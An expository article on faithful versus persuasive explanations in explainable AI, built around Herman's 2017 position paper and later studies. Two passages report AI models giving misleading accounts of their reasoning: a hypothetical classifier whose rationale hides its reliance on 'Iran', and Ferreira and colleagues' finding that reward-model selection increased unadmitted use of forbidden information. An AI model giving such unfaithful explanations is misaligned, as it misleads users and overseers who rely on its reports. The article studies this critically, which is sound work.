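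Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using people's opinions of an explanation's quality in any test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Later in 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg came closer to Herman's view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They still treated "persuasiveness" as a synonym for plausibility, but proposed regarding plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. They noted that people explain things to teach, to assign blame and to justify themselves, among other purposes. A person who asks a model for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be talked into it. Their proposal, like Herman's word "strategy", emphasizes what the explainer is trying to achieve.

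They illustrated the point with an invented film review, whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only disappointed that it is so short. In the system that classifies the review, one part selects some words and a second part predicts from those words alone whether the review is positive or negative. Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the prediction is based only on them. Suppose the system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and wrongly calls this one negative. Suppose also that its training rewarded selections that resemble the ones people make. Few people would give "Iran" as their reason, so training favours a first part that detects "Iran" but passes the word "disappointed" to the second part, which makes the error look like an innocent mistake to the user.

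By the accepted standard, the system has sacrificed no faithfulness, so Herman's definition would not count this explanation as persuasive, even though it was selected in training for how it would look. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a definition based on a measured loss of faithfulness fails to identify persuasion when the measure misses the loss.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) altered Herman's contrast in another way. In *Explaining Explanations*, they reported her as warning that researchers might create "persuasive systems rather than transparent systems", but she had contrasted persuasive explanations with descriptive ones. A descriptive explanation does not necessarily make a system transparent. For example, a bank could give its customers the most faithful two-condition rule for a neural network, and the network would remain as opaque as before.

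*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) uses a similar word, "persuasibility", for a desirable quality in an explanation. Researchers often measure it by comparing the explanation with what human annotators marked as important. The paper recommends this mainly for uncontentious tasks, such as detecting objects in pictures, because different groups of users may mark different things in complicated tasks. A high score shows that the explanation resembles a person's. Unlike Herman's term, it doesn't imply that anyone gave up faithfulness to achieve this.

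*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also combines two ideas, defining plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it aligns with human reasoning. They report that most studies of the explanations language models give for their own answers measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote. They object that both methods tend to ignore who the person is. An explanation full of medical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning in it. Similarly, in the loan example, "high income and home owner" is convincing only to somebody who already holds a particular mistaken belief.

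"Persuasive" is still used as an ordinary adjective. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it to describe an explanation's effect on the reader, without suggesting that anyone chose the explanation to produce that effect.

### A withdrawn position paper

Herman described her work as a position paper, and it contains no experiments. She presented it on 7 December 2017 at a symposium on interpretable machine learning at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference. The call for papers, which Andrew Gelman posted on his blog as *Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), asked for extended abstracts of two to four pages and welcomed perspectives for or against interpretability in general. It scheduled decisions for three days after the submission deadline. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list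 25 papers, including hers. Given the short format and quick review, it is not very surprising that some of her definitions are in tension.

On 30 October 2019, Herman withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv, but she did not retract its ideas. She wrote in her note there that she was "not happy with the writing and presentation of these ideas" and hoped to submit an updated and extended version in 2020.

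The extended version does not seem to have appeared. Bernease Herman's publication list on dblp, last updated in September 2025, includes later work on auditing algorithms, privacy and teaching data science, but nothing on descriptive and persuasive explanations. The list omits the 2017 paper, so it could also be missing a later version. Jacovi and Goldberg still cited the original in both of their 2020 papers, months after Herman had withdrawn it.

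## How could human evaluation push a whole field towards persuasion?

Herman thought that research on explanations could drift towards persuasion even if no researcher set out to persuade anyone. Her argument is about which methods survive, and it has five steps:

1. Researchers design methods to keep explanations simple, for example by limiting the number of words, but then judge the results by how people respond.
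2. People understand and trust models better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, there comes a point where an explanation scores higher for resembling them than for matching the underlying model.
3. Only the methods with top scores reach publication.
4. Other researchers imitate those methods, perhaps without knowing which features earned the scores.
5. Over many rounds, the field's methods come to fit the people who judge them, and researchers lose control over how much faithfulness they are giving up.

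Herman used the term implicit human cognitive bias for "characteristics shared across all human users" that affect how well an explanation system performs. Averaging scores across more judges may cancel out individual biases, such as the opposite prejudices of two loan officers, but it doesn't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting an image classifier to use the animal and not the snow behind it.

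She supports only the first step with a source, the LIME paper. For the second step she writes "Studies have shown" but cites no studies, and she later treats the same claim as an open question. The last three steps are speculation. They are reasonable, since conferences favor high scores and researchers build on published work, but she has no data on either.

The second step also depends on the kind of test, a distinction Herman does not make. A rating or a forced choice can easily reward an explanation for agreeing with a mistaken user, but forward simulation is much less likely to. The loan officer, for example, would predict fewer of the model's decisions with the rule she finds obvious than with the descriptive one.

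Even if people reward familiarity, selection need not make explanations less faithful. Suppose that methods vary in faithfulness and in how well they fit people's expectations, and that the two are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. If people's scores reflect both equally and the top-scoring tenth of methods are published, the published methods will be 1.24 standard deviations more faithful than average. That is less than the 1.75 from selecting on faithfulness alone, but it is still an improvement. Faithfulness falls only if the familiar-looking methods tend to be less faithful and familiarity sways the judges more than any faithfulness they can detect. Herman assumes the first of these conditions from her first sentence, where she treats describing the model and suiting the user as conflicting aims.

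### The table of tasks and methods

Herman based his objection to Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposed search for latent factors on this argument. In their table, with tasks as rows and methods as columns, a cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique, would then describe each task and method by a few numbers that together roughly reproduce the cells. Film recommendation systems use it to predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen, and here it could suggest a method for a task that nobody had tried. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that the numbers might represent things like the user's available time, the user's expertise, or how many separate items an explanation contains.

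Herman called this an important analysis to pursue, but expected biased results unless the table contained a balanced range of methods, applications and performance measures. If earlier human evaluation had eliminated every method whose explanations surprise experts, agreement with experts would hardly vary among the remaining methods, and the analysis couldn't detect its influence. If some surprising methods survived and scored badly, agreement with experts would show up as a factor of interpretability, and researchers might mistake it for a desirable property.

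Balancing the columns would fix the first problem but not the second. However, the cells record performance on real tasks, and a doctor who likes an explanation because it confirms a wrong belief will not necessarily diagnose more patients correctly. The table is therefore less exposed to the bias Herman described than ratings would be. Doshi-Velez and Kim had also noticed that experts might prefer a larger model "which confirms facts they know" to a smaller, more opaque one. They listed this as a need that explanations may have to meet, whereas Herman thought such preferences contaminated evaluations.

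Herman thought that other fields could tolerate the bias better. Machine translation also relies on human judges, but its aim is to match human performance. If all good translators share a habit, a program that picks it up has become a better translator. An explanation has to match the underlying model rather than its judges, and the model may work in a way that no person would expect.

### Simplifying as a separate step

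One of Herman's two suggested remedies is to build the explanation in two stages. The researcher first produces a descriptive explanation, simplified only by using inputs that people can recognise, and then alters it to suit the user. In her example, the standard tree-growing algorithm CART produces a decision tree 40 levels deep, and the researcher then removes everything below level 10. This reduces the maximum number of endpoints from about a trillion to 1,024.

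This lets researchers measure how much the simplification reduces agreement with the underlying model. If the full tree agreed with the model on 97% of inputs and the cut tree on 88%, the reduction would be nine percentage points. Herman added that the first stage needs no human participants, which makes research on it faster and cheaper.

In her example, though, the separation doesn't change the explanation the user sees. CART normally chooses its splits from the top down without looking ahead, so cutting the tree at level 10 gives the same tree as stopping the algorithm there. The separation does give the researcher a record of what was lost in the cut. The bias can still return in the second stage if someone decides where to cut by asking people which tree they like. It may also have entered before the first stage, if researchers chose decision trees because trees had done well with earlier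 judges.

### Writing the user into the objective

The other remedy is to add the user's expectations to the formula that the explanation method optimises. Herman illustrated this with user conviction, the tendency of a person or group to trust their own judgement over the explanation. She gave it as a single number *C* between 0 and 1, and wrote this term:

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \bigl(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

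For each input *x<sub>i</sub>*, the measure takes the difference between the output the user expects and the output the explanation predicts. A method that minimises the total of these differences is penalised for contradicting the user, and the penalty is larger for more stubborn users.

Herman did not write out the rest of the objective. The simplest reconstruction adds a squared error for faithfulness. For a single input, let *f* be the model's output, *u* what the user expects and *e* what the explanation reports:

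$$\min_e\ \bigl[(f-e)^2 + C(u-e)^2\bigr] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{f + Cu}{1 + C}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *e* to zero gives the solution. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 0.2 probability of defaulting, the loan officer expects 0.8, and her conviction is 0.5. The explanation then gives a probability of (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4. If her conviction were zero, it would give the model's actual figure, 0.2, and if her conviction were 1, it would give 0.5, halfway between the model and the officer.

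Such a shift can reverse the model's apparent decision. For example, the bank might refuse anyone whose figure is above 0.5. If the model's figure is 0.4 and the officer still expects 0.8, the explanation gives about 0.53, and the officer would wrongly conclude that the model refuses the applicant. The formula also corrects people least when they are most certain, which seems backwards if the purpose is to show them how the model works.

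The term makes one part of the bias visible, because an auditor can read the value of *C*, set it to zero and see how the explanation changes. But it deliberately adds the user's beliefs to the explanation and doesn't remove any existing bias. Herman acknowledged that any trait missing from the formula would still contribute to the implicit bias, and that collecting information about what users know is expensive and always incomplete. If researchers tune *C* to whatever value earns the best ratings, the selection process she described starts again, with *C* as the trait that spreads.

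A later method, from *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022), has a similar formula but avoids the worst of this problem. It produces counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the model's output. The paper's example is a patient at risk of diabetes. The smallest change might involve blood sugar and carbohydrate in grams, but a patient who thinks in terms of exercise and weight would find advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg more useful. The method minimises the size of the change plus a weight λ times the part of the change that involves features the user doesn't know about.

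On a breast cancer dataset with λ set to 6, this cut the unfamiliar part of the change from an average of 7.27 to 1.25, while the total change rose from 8.82 to 10.74 (both are squared distances). Explanations using only familiar features would have raised the total to 22.42, and none existed for 11% of cases. No users took part. The researchers simulated a user's knowledge with a shallow decision tree and chose λ to give interesting results.

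This method only considers changes that alter the model's output, so every explanation it returns is true of the model, unlike the blended figure of 0.4. The user's knowledge affects which true explanation the method picks, which avoids a false report but still leaves Weller's worry about convenient selection. Jeyasothy and colleagues also pointed out that the term can be reversed to favour features the user does *not* already know about. Herman's formula doesn't allow this, because it always penalises contradicting the user.

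### How many researchers test explanations on people?

If researchers keep or drop methods based on human scores, a fair number of papers should report those scores. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20% over the years, while other quantitative tests became slightly more common.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in a large database, 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read these and counted 128 that had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the total. This is almost certainly too low, because their list of phrases left out "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. They allowed for a tenfold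 error, which would raise the figure to 7%.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. They ran the same check on papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

| Survey | Papers | Tested on people |
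|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, 2014–2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues, about ten years | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine learning | 617 | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, CVPR 2025 | 79 | 19% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, ACL 2025 | 108 | 20% |

The surveys cover different conferences and count differently, so the table doesn't establish a decline. But on almost any reading, no more than about a fifth of papers test explanations on people. This counts against the literal version of Herman's argument, because a field can't overfit to tests it mostly doesn't run. There is also some pressure towards faithfulness, since 56% of the 617 papers claimed to test it. That pressure is weaker than it sounds because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, tests of faithfulness measure different things, and a method can pass some and fail others.

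When researchers do involve people, their tests are often the kind that should worry Herman. Suh and colleagues found many papers that asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously defective alternative. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

The publication step is also hard to confirm. Small experiments should err in both directions, so a lack of small experiments with disappointing results is a sign of publication bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found possible bias towards experiments in which people with AI help outperformed people working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new papers appear, also found that smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI help, though a second check did not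 indicate any missing experiments. These findings make it more plausible that favourable results are more likely to be published, but they concern AI assistance in general and do not compare explanation methods or measure faithfulness.

### Expectations without participants

Human expectations can influence research even when a study has no human participants. Many automated tests compare an explanation with what an expert or annotator considers correct, for example by checking whether a heatmap falls on the object in the picture. Nauta and colleagues class such tests under "coherence", meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. Coherence was one of the two properties that papers measured most often, and papers that measured only one property often chose it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this kind of testing tempting but dangerous.

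Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automated tests and included plausibility among seven desirable qualities, but also explained why it can mislead. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, either the model relies on snow or the explanation method has failed, and a person can't tell which from the picture. Either way, the method would score poorly on a test of agreement with experts, even though it has found a real flaw if the model does rely on snow.

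So Herman's mechanism may be stronger without user studies than with them. A well-designed user study, such as one that uses forward simulation, can catch a plausible but false explanation, but comparing the explanation with an annotator's outline of a wolf can't, and neither can picking the most sensible-looking examples for a paper.

Some evidence suggests that people who use these methods choose them in the way she feared. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 25 researchers and data scientists looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. When the two disagreed, participants said which they would rely on and why. In 32% of the reasons, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. One participant judged an explanation by guessing how the model behaved, writing that it "seems unlikely that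 all features contributed to a positive classification". Another 33% of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7.0%.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 researchers and practitioners described a project in which they had used explanations. Of these, 47.1% gave the method's popularity as a reason for choosing it, and 29.4% gave the rigorous research behind it. Because the explanations matched expectations, five people (14.7%) assumed they were correct without checking. Both studies were small, and neither traced a method's popularity back to high scores in human evaluations. They separately support the steps about expectations and imitation, but don't show that one leads to the other.

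### Selection inside a single model

The process is easier to observe when a program does the selecting. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) pointed out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that the reward model receives only the text of an explanation and cannot check it against what the language model did.

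In one experiment, researchers gave a language model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. To check whether it did so anyway, they swapped the solution for an unrelated one and measured how far accuracy fell. In another experiment, the model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. The reward model tended to give correct maths answers a lower score if the explanation mentioned that the model had used the book. The researchers then had the language model write up to 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

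For the maths problems, selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the model's dependence on the book did not grow. Swapping the solution lowered accuracy by 18.8 points before selection and 15.0 after. The pronoun task is closer to what Herman described. There, the effect of naming a profession on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When the researchers trained the model on the reward model's choices, dependence on the forbidden information increased in seven of eight comparisons, without a matching increase in admissions.

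Ferreira and colleagues reran each question without the forbidden information and showed the reward model whether the answer had changed. They did not try to reduce its preference for agreeable explanations, but it could now give lower scores to explanations that left out the real cause, and the language model produced fewer misleading ones.

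## Must an explanation lose completeness to be understood?

Herman treated describing a model and suiting its user as conflicting aims. Gilpin and colleagues described a more general conflict in explanations, between interpretability and completeness. The goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way people can understand, which requires simple descriptions in words the user already knows. The goal of completeness is to describe the system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

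"Explaining Explanations" (2018), a survey by Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, says it is difficult for an explanation to be both complete and easy to understand, because the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. The survey includes no experiment on this, but it gives the example of DeepRED, a method that converts a neural network into a decision tree. The tree can match the network closely, but it can be very large.

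Gilpin and colleagues wanted systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple explanations, partly because they considered it unethical to win trust with a simplification whose limits users can't understand. They also wanted researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness.

### The curve for the loan model

As before, the bank's model approves applicants with high income and low debt, or with a home and long employment. Suppose the bank can explain the model with any rule that joins a limited number of these four facts with "and" or "or". The table gives one of the best rules for each limit.

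| Facts allowed | Approve if the applicant has | Agrees with model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (refuse everybody) | 9 of 16 |
| 1 | High income | 11 of 16 |
| 2 | High income and low debt | 13 of 16 |
| 3 | High income and low debt, or a home | 13 of 16 |
| 4 | High income and low debt, or a home and long employment | 16 of 16 |

Accuracy does not rise steadily with the rule's length. Adding a third fact makes the rule longer but no more accurate, because home ownership affects the model's output only in combination with long employment.

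Suppose a second explanation method adds facts in the order that customers find most natural: income, home ownership, debt, employment. With two facts, it can do no better than 11 of 16, the same as with income alone. But it ties with the first method at one, three and four facts, so a researcher who compared them only at those points would conclude that they were equally good.

A single comparison can also fail to show what happens when a user asks for more detail. Two banks might tell customers about income and debt and both score 13 of 16, but if only one can supply the full rule on request, its customers are better off.

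However, the number of facts in the table is only a stand-in for interpretability. The full rule fits in a sentence that most loan officers could follow, so the bank can have an explanation of this model that is both complete and understandable. The claimed conflict concerns much larger models, such as Gilpin and colleagues' example, ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

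### Complete for whom?

Gilpin and colleagues wrote that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of completeness, which depends on anticipating behaviour. ResNet performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, and a person doing one per second without a break would need about 317 years. A computer could do them quickly, but it would just be running the model.

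The definition leaves out who is doing the anticipating. It helps to separate how much of the model's behaviour follows from an explanation in principle from how much a particular reader can work out:

$$T(E) = \Pr\bigl[\,g_E(x) = f(x)\,\bigr], \qquad U_r(E) = \Pr\bigl[\,r_E(x) = f(x)\,\bigr]$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's output for an input *x*, *g<sub>E</sub>(x)* is the output that follows from explanation *E* if nobody makes a mistake, and *r<sub>E</sub>(x)* is what reader *r* predicts after reading *E*. *T* is the completeness of the text, and *U* is the completeness the reader can use, which forward simulation estimates. For the list of ResNet's parameters, *T* is 1, but the list would hardly improve a person's guesses.

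A more complete explanation can make a reader's predictions less accurate. Suppose the loan officer applies the two-fact rule perfectly but misapplies the four-fact rule in a quarter of cases. She then predicts 13 of 16 decisions correctly with the two-fact rule and 12 with the four-fact rule. The four-fact rule gives her more correct predictions only if she misapplies it in fewer than 3 of the 16 cases.

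Whether completeness conflicts with interpretability therefore depends on the kind of completeness. A text that determines every output of a large network will usually be too long to read, although equally complete explanations can differ in length. A printed list of all 16 loan decisions is longer than the one-sentence rule but exactly as complete. Usable completeness requires understanding, so making an explanation easier to follow can increase usable completeness, until the simplification leaves out too much.

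Gilpin and colleagues also suggested that an explanation could be complete about one important characteristic, such as whether a model relies on a particular pattern, and still be easier to read than an account of every decision. For example, "the bank's model never considers age" completely answers a customer who asks about age.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

An explanation can contain false statements or omit true ones. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had already distinguished these two faults in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They called an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler algorithm in place of the real one, and less complete if it describes only part of the real one.

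In the loan example, "we approve anyone with high income and low debt" is sound but incomplete, while "we approve only people with high income and low debt" is false because the model also approves three other combinations. A fidelity test would score both statements 13 out of 16 if it assumed that everyone else was refused. The bank can still shorten its explanation without saying anything false, as long as it makes clear that there are other ways to qualify.

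Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender to see how the soundness and completeness of explanations affect users' understanding. The system found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the user's, took artists from their listening histories, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each received one of four sets of explanations on paper, listened to recommended songs, and said why they thought the system had chosen each one.

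| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some of the real 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, certainty, flow chart of the system |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty |
| High | Low | Some of the real 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with a single question | 15 similar listeners, certainty, flow chart of the system |

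The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements the person made about the recommender. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

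Soundness alone did not help much. People who saw the real trees but little else had some of the worst scores. The two groups with the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others. The group with single-question trees and high completeness had the second-highest average score, but gave the three lowest trust ratings. One person in that group could not understand why the explanations kept returning to loudness.

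The results suggest that adding information can make an explanation easier to use, but each group had only four or five people. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, since people given more facts had more correct things to repeat. Even the fullest version's sheet for a song showed only four of the 100 trees, far less than a list of parameters would, so the experiment covered only the more readable end of the trade-off between readability and completeness.

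It also gave an example of people not using complete information. Every participant received a full list of the song features the recommender could use, yet all of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics.

### Revealing detail in stages

If readers differ in how much detail they can use, a system could let them choose how much to see. Springer and Whittaker arrived at this idea in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. The program uses a simple linear model with weights for 600 words. One version showed only a meter for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating.

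In the first study, the researchers analysed responses from 74 people who used each version to write about an emotional experience. Beforehand, the participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 on which version they preferred, and their trust in the two did not differ measurably.

Both versions of the meter used the same model, which scored words one at a time, but nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain version thought it took the whole context of their writing into account. The lack of detail let these users imagine a more sophisticated program. It also hid mistakes. One participant rejected the coloured version because it had marked "isolated" as unimportant, although the word expressed the most negative thought in the text.

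In the second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students and analysed ten of the interviews. Several students thought the program coloured too many words. Some were confused that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of the word to low mood. Others expected the meter to reflect the ratio of green words to red ones. One of them eventually worked out that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

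Half of the students saw the colours only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One of them wanted to press it again for more explanation. Springer and Whittaker proposed a design in which each press reveals more: first a sentence about how the program works, then the few most influential words, then the remaining words, and then details of the data or the model. Users could then stop at different points on Gilpin and colleagues' curve.

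They did not test this sequence, and their own results had revealed a drawback in its first stage. A user who never presses the button may keep believing that the program understands whole paragraphs.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a direct test of staged explanations with 32 participants. They read about the training data of a property recommendation tool, either in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps. Then they wrote critiques of the tool. People who read the details in steps wrote the best critiques, and reported about as much mental effort as people who read a summary. Detailed explanations shown all at once were not consistently better than summaries.

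Since both detailed versions contained the same information, the results suggest that presentation affected how much of it people could use. But each version had only about eight people, so the differences are uncertain. The experiment measured how well people criticised the tool, not how well they could predict its recommendations.

### Predicting algorithms without reading their parameters

A model with billions of parameters can still be easy to predict. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational simplicity, which concerns how an algorithm works internally, from cognitive simplicity, which concerns how easily a person can grasp what it does. For example, most people could predict whether a large language model would classify a post as political, because they would classify it the same way themselves.

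They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- Available: the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
- Compact: the algorithm follows one concept, or several that people think of as one, such as likes and views as "engagement".
- Aligned: the algorithm applies the concept in much the same way as the person would.

To test this, the researchers created 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts and registered their hypothesis in advance. They recruited 1,250 people, about 50 for each algorithm. Each person saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked, without any description of how it worked. After practice questions with feedback, participants predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher.

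For the five algorithms that met all three conditions, people were right 85% of the time on average. For the other 20, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. Even the least predictable of the five scored 79.6%, higher than the most predictable of the others, at 61.6%.

Two of the five sorted posts by likes or by date, but the other three used large machine learning models to score posts for severe toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. By contrast, sorting by the number of first-person pronouns takes very little computation, but people could not predict it well because few thought of it.

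"It puts well-written posts first" is a very short description of an algorithm that runs on GPT-4o, yet people could predict that algorithm's choices about 80% of the time or better. This is evidence that an explanation doesn't have to be long to be predictive. The participants had to discover the concept for themselves, so they might have done better if the system had told them. Those who described their algorithm completely correctly were right 97.5% of the time.

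The task was fairly easy, however, because each pair contained a post the algorithm ranked very high and one it ranked very low. The experiment also covered only one kind of algorithm and one topic. The third condition is nearly circular, since a person who has identified the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will make the same choices.

Some people also predicted well for the wrong reasons. Two participants whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns scored nearly perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, which happened to work for the posts they saw. Similarly, ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85% of pairs. This is a problem if completeness is defined by how well an explanation lets people anticipate behaviour, because a false explanation can do well on that measure.

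Someone told only that the husky classifier "recognises wolves" would have correctly predicted its output for every photograph the students saw except the two that could reveal its reliance on snow. Popowski and colleagues acknowledged that predicting errors often requires some knowledge of an algorithm's internals.

### Building the explanation into the model

Developers can also design a model so that the parts people read are the parts that produce its output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They built an automated system that labelled the training text with about 33,700 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tone, then added a layer of concepts just before the part of the model that chooses words.

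At each position in a text, an ordinary language model produces a long list of numbers, *h*, and uses it to score every possible next word. Steerling-8B splits *h* into three parts: a weighted sum of named concepts, *k*; a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model found in training, *u*; and whatever is left over, *ε*. The score for a word *y* is then:

$$\ell_y = k^\top W_y + u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

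where *W<sub>y</sub>* is the list of weights for that word. The contribution of each concept can be read directly from this sum, without a separate explanation model that might be unfaithful.

The three parts would sum exactly even if the concepts contributed almost nothing, because the leftover is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*. Madsen and colleagues therefore measured the share of the score's total magnitude that came from concepts, which was 87.6% for Steerling-8B. This figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones about three to one, so it is not the share that a person could read as familiar ideas.

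Their main question was whether interpretability reduces a model's capability, which is a different trade-off from the one Gilpin and colleagues described. The loss was modest, with Steerling-8B coming within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concept layer slightly changed how performance improved with computing power, and the researchers found no sign that the loss was growing. Their four measures of interpretability, including how accurately the model detected concepts, improved as computing power increased.

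There was still a tradeoff, though. When the researchers tried removing the leftover part, the concepts accounted for 100% of the score by construction, but the model lost so much capability that they kept that part.

The explanations people see still involve a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. Steerling-8B's explanations rank the concepts that contributed most to a passage, and a short list omits the smaller contributions. The list also doesn't explain how the rest of the network computed which concepts were present. Madsen and colleagues wrote that they did not claim the entire model was understandable to humans.

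A concept's name can be incomplete too. In one example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Even if the model reported exactly how much this concept contributed to a word, a reader would still misunderstand why.

To test the concept names, they showed annotators words that were unusually common in the text labelled with a concept and asked them to rate how well different names fitted those words. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones. This is good evidence that the names make sense to people, but the annotators judged them against labelled text and did not try to predict what Steerling-8B would write.

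## Do people in fact prefer simpler explanations?

Herman describes a preference for simplicity among researchers, who limit the size of an explanation because they expect people to understand and trust a small one more easily. She also wrote that human evaluations may reward an explanation for agreeing with a user's mistaken understanding of the model "despite the explanation becoming more complex or less faithful". Gilpin and colleagues credited her with noting that human evaluations imply a "strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions", but her paper reports no such finding.

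These claims can predict opposite preferences. In the loan example, suppose the officer who expects banks to favour well-paid home owners also expects them to value a steady job. The rule "high income, a home and long employment" would closely match her expectations, but it agrees with the model in only 11 of the 16 cases. The shorter rule "high income and low debt" agrees in 13. A preference for simplicity would favour the shorter, more faithful rule here, while a preference for the familiar would lead her to the longer one.

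Much research on explanations assumes that simplicity is valuable. Dembinsky and colleagues found that conciseness is one of the most common stand-ins for interpretability in automated tests, although they accept that only tests on people can measure interpretability. Dinu and colleagues listed "simpler models are more interpretable" among the assumptions their experiment was meant to examine, and warned that a model's complexity is often a misleading guide to its interpretability.

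### Easy to apply and easy to accept

The word "interpretable" covers at least two qualities, which *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines separately. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Researchers can score comprehensibility against correct answers, much as in forward simulation, but they have to ask for opinions to measure plausibility.

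A rule can be easy to apply and still convince nobody, for example that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. A short explanation can also be hard to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the cartoonist Randall Munroe's idea of directing a driver to turn left at every opportunity, except onto prime-numbered highways and streets that share a name with a president.

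The distinction helps reconcile some earlier experiments. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people who used larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, so larger models were less comprehensible. But in a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a method that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a conclusion.

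What people already know may matter too. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models on two topics. The students considered larger models easier to understand for labour, which they were likely to know about, and smaller models easier for contact lenses, which were unfamiliar.

### Choosing between short rules and long ones

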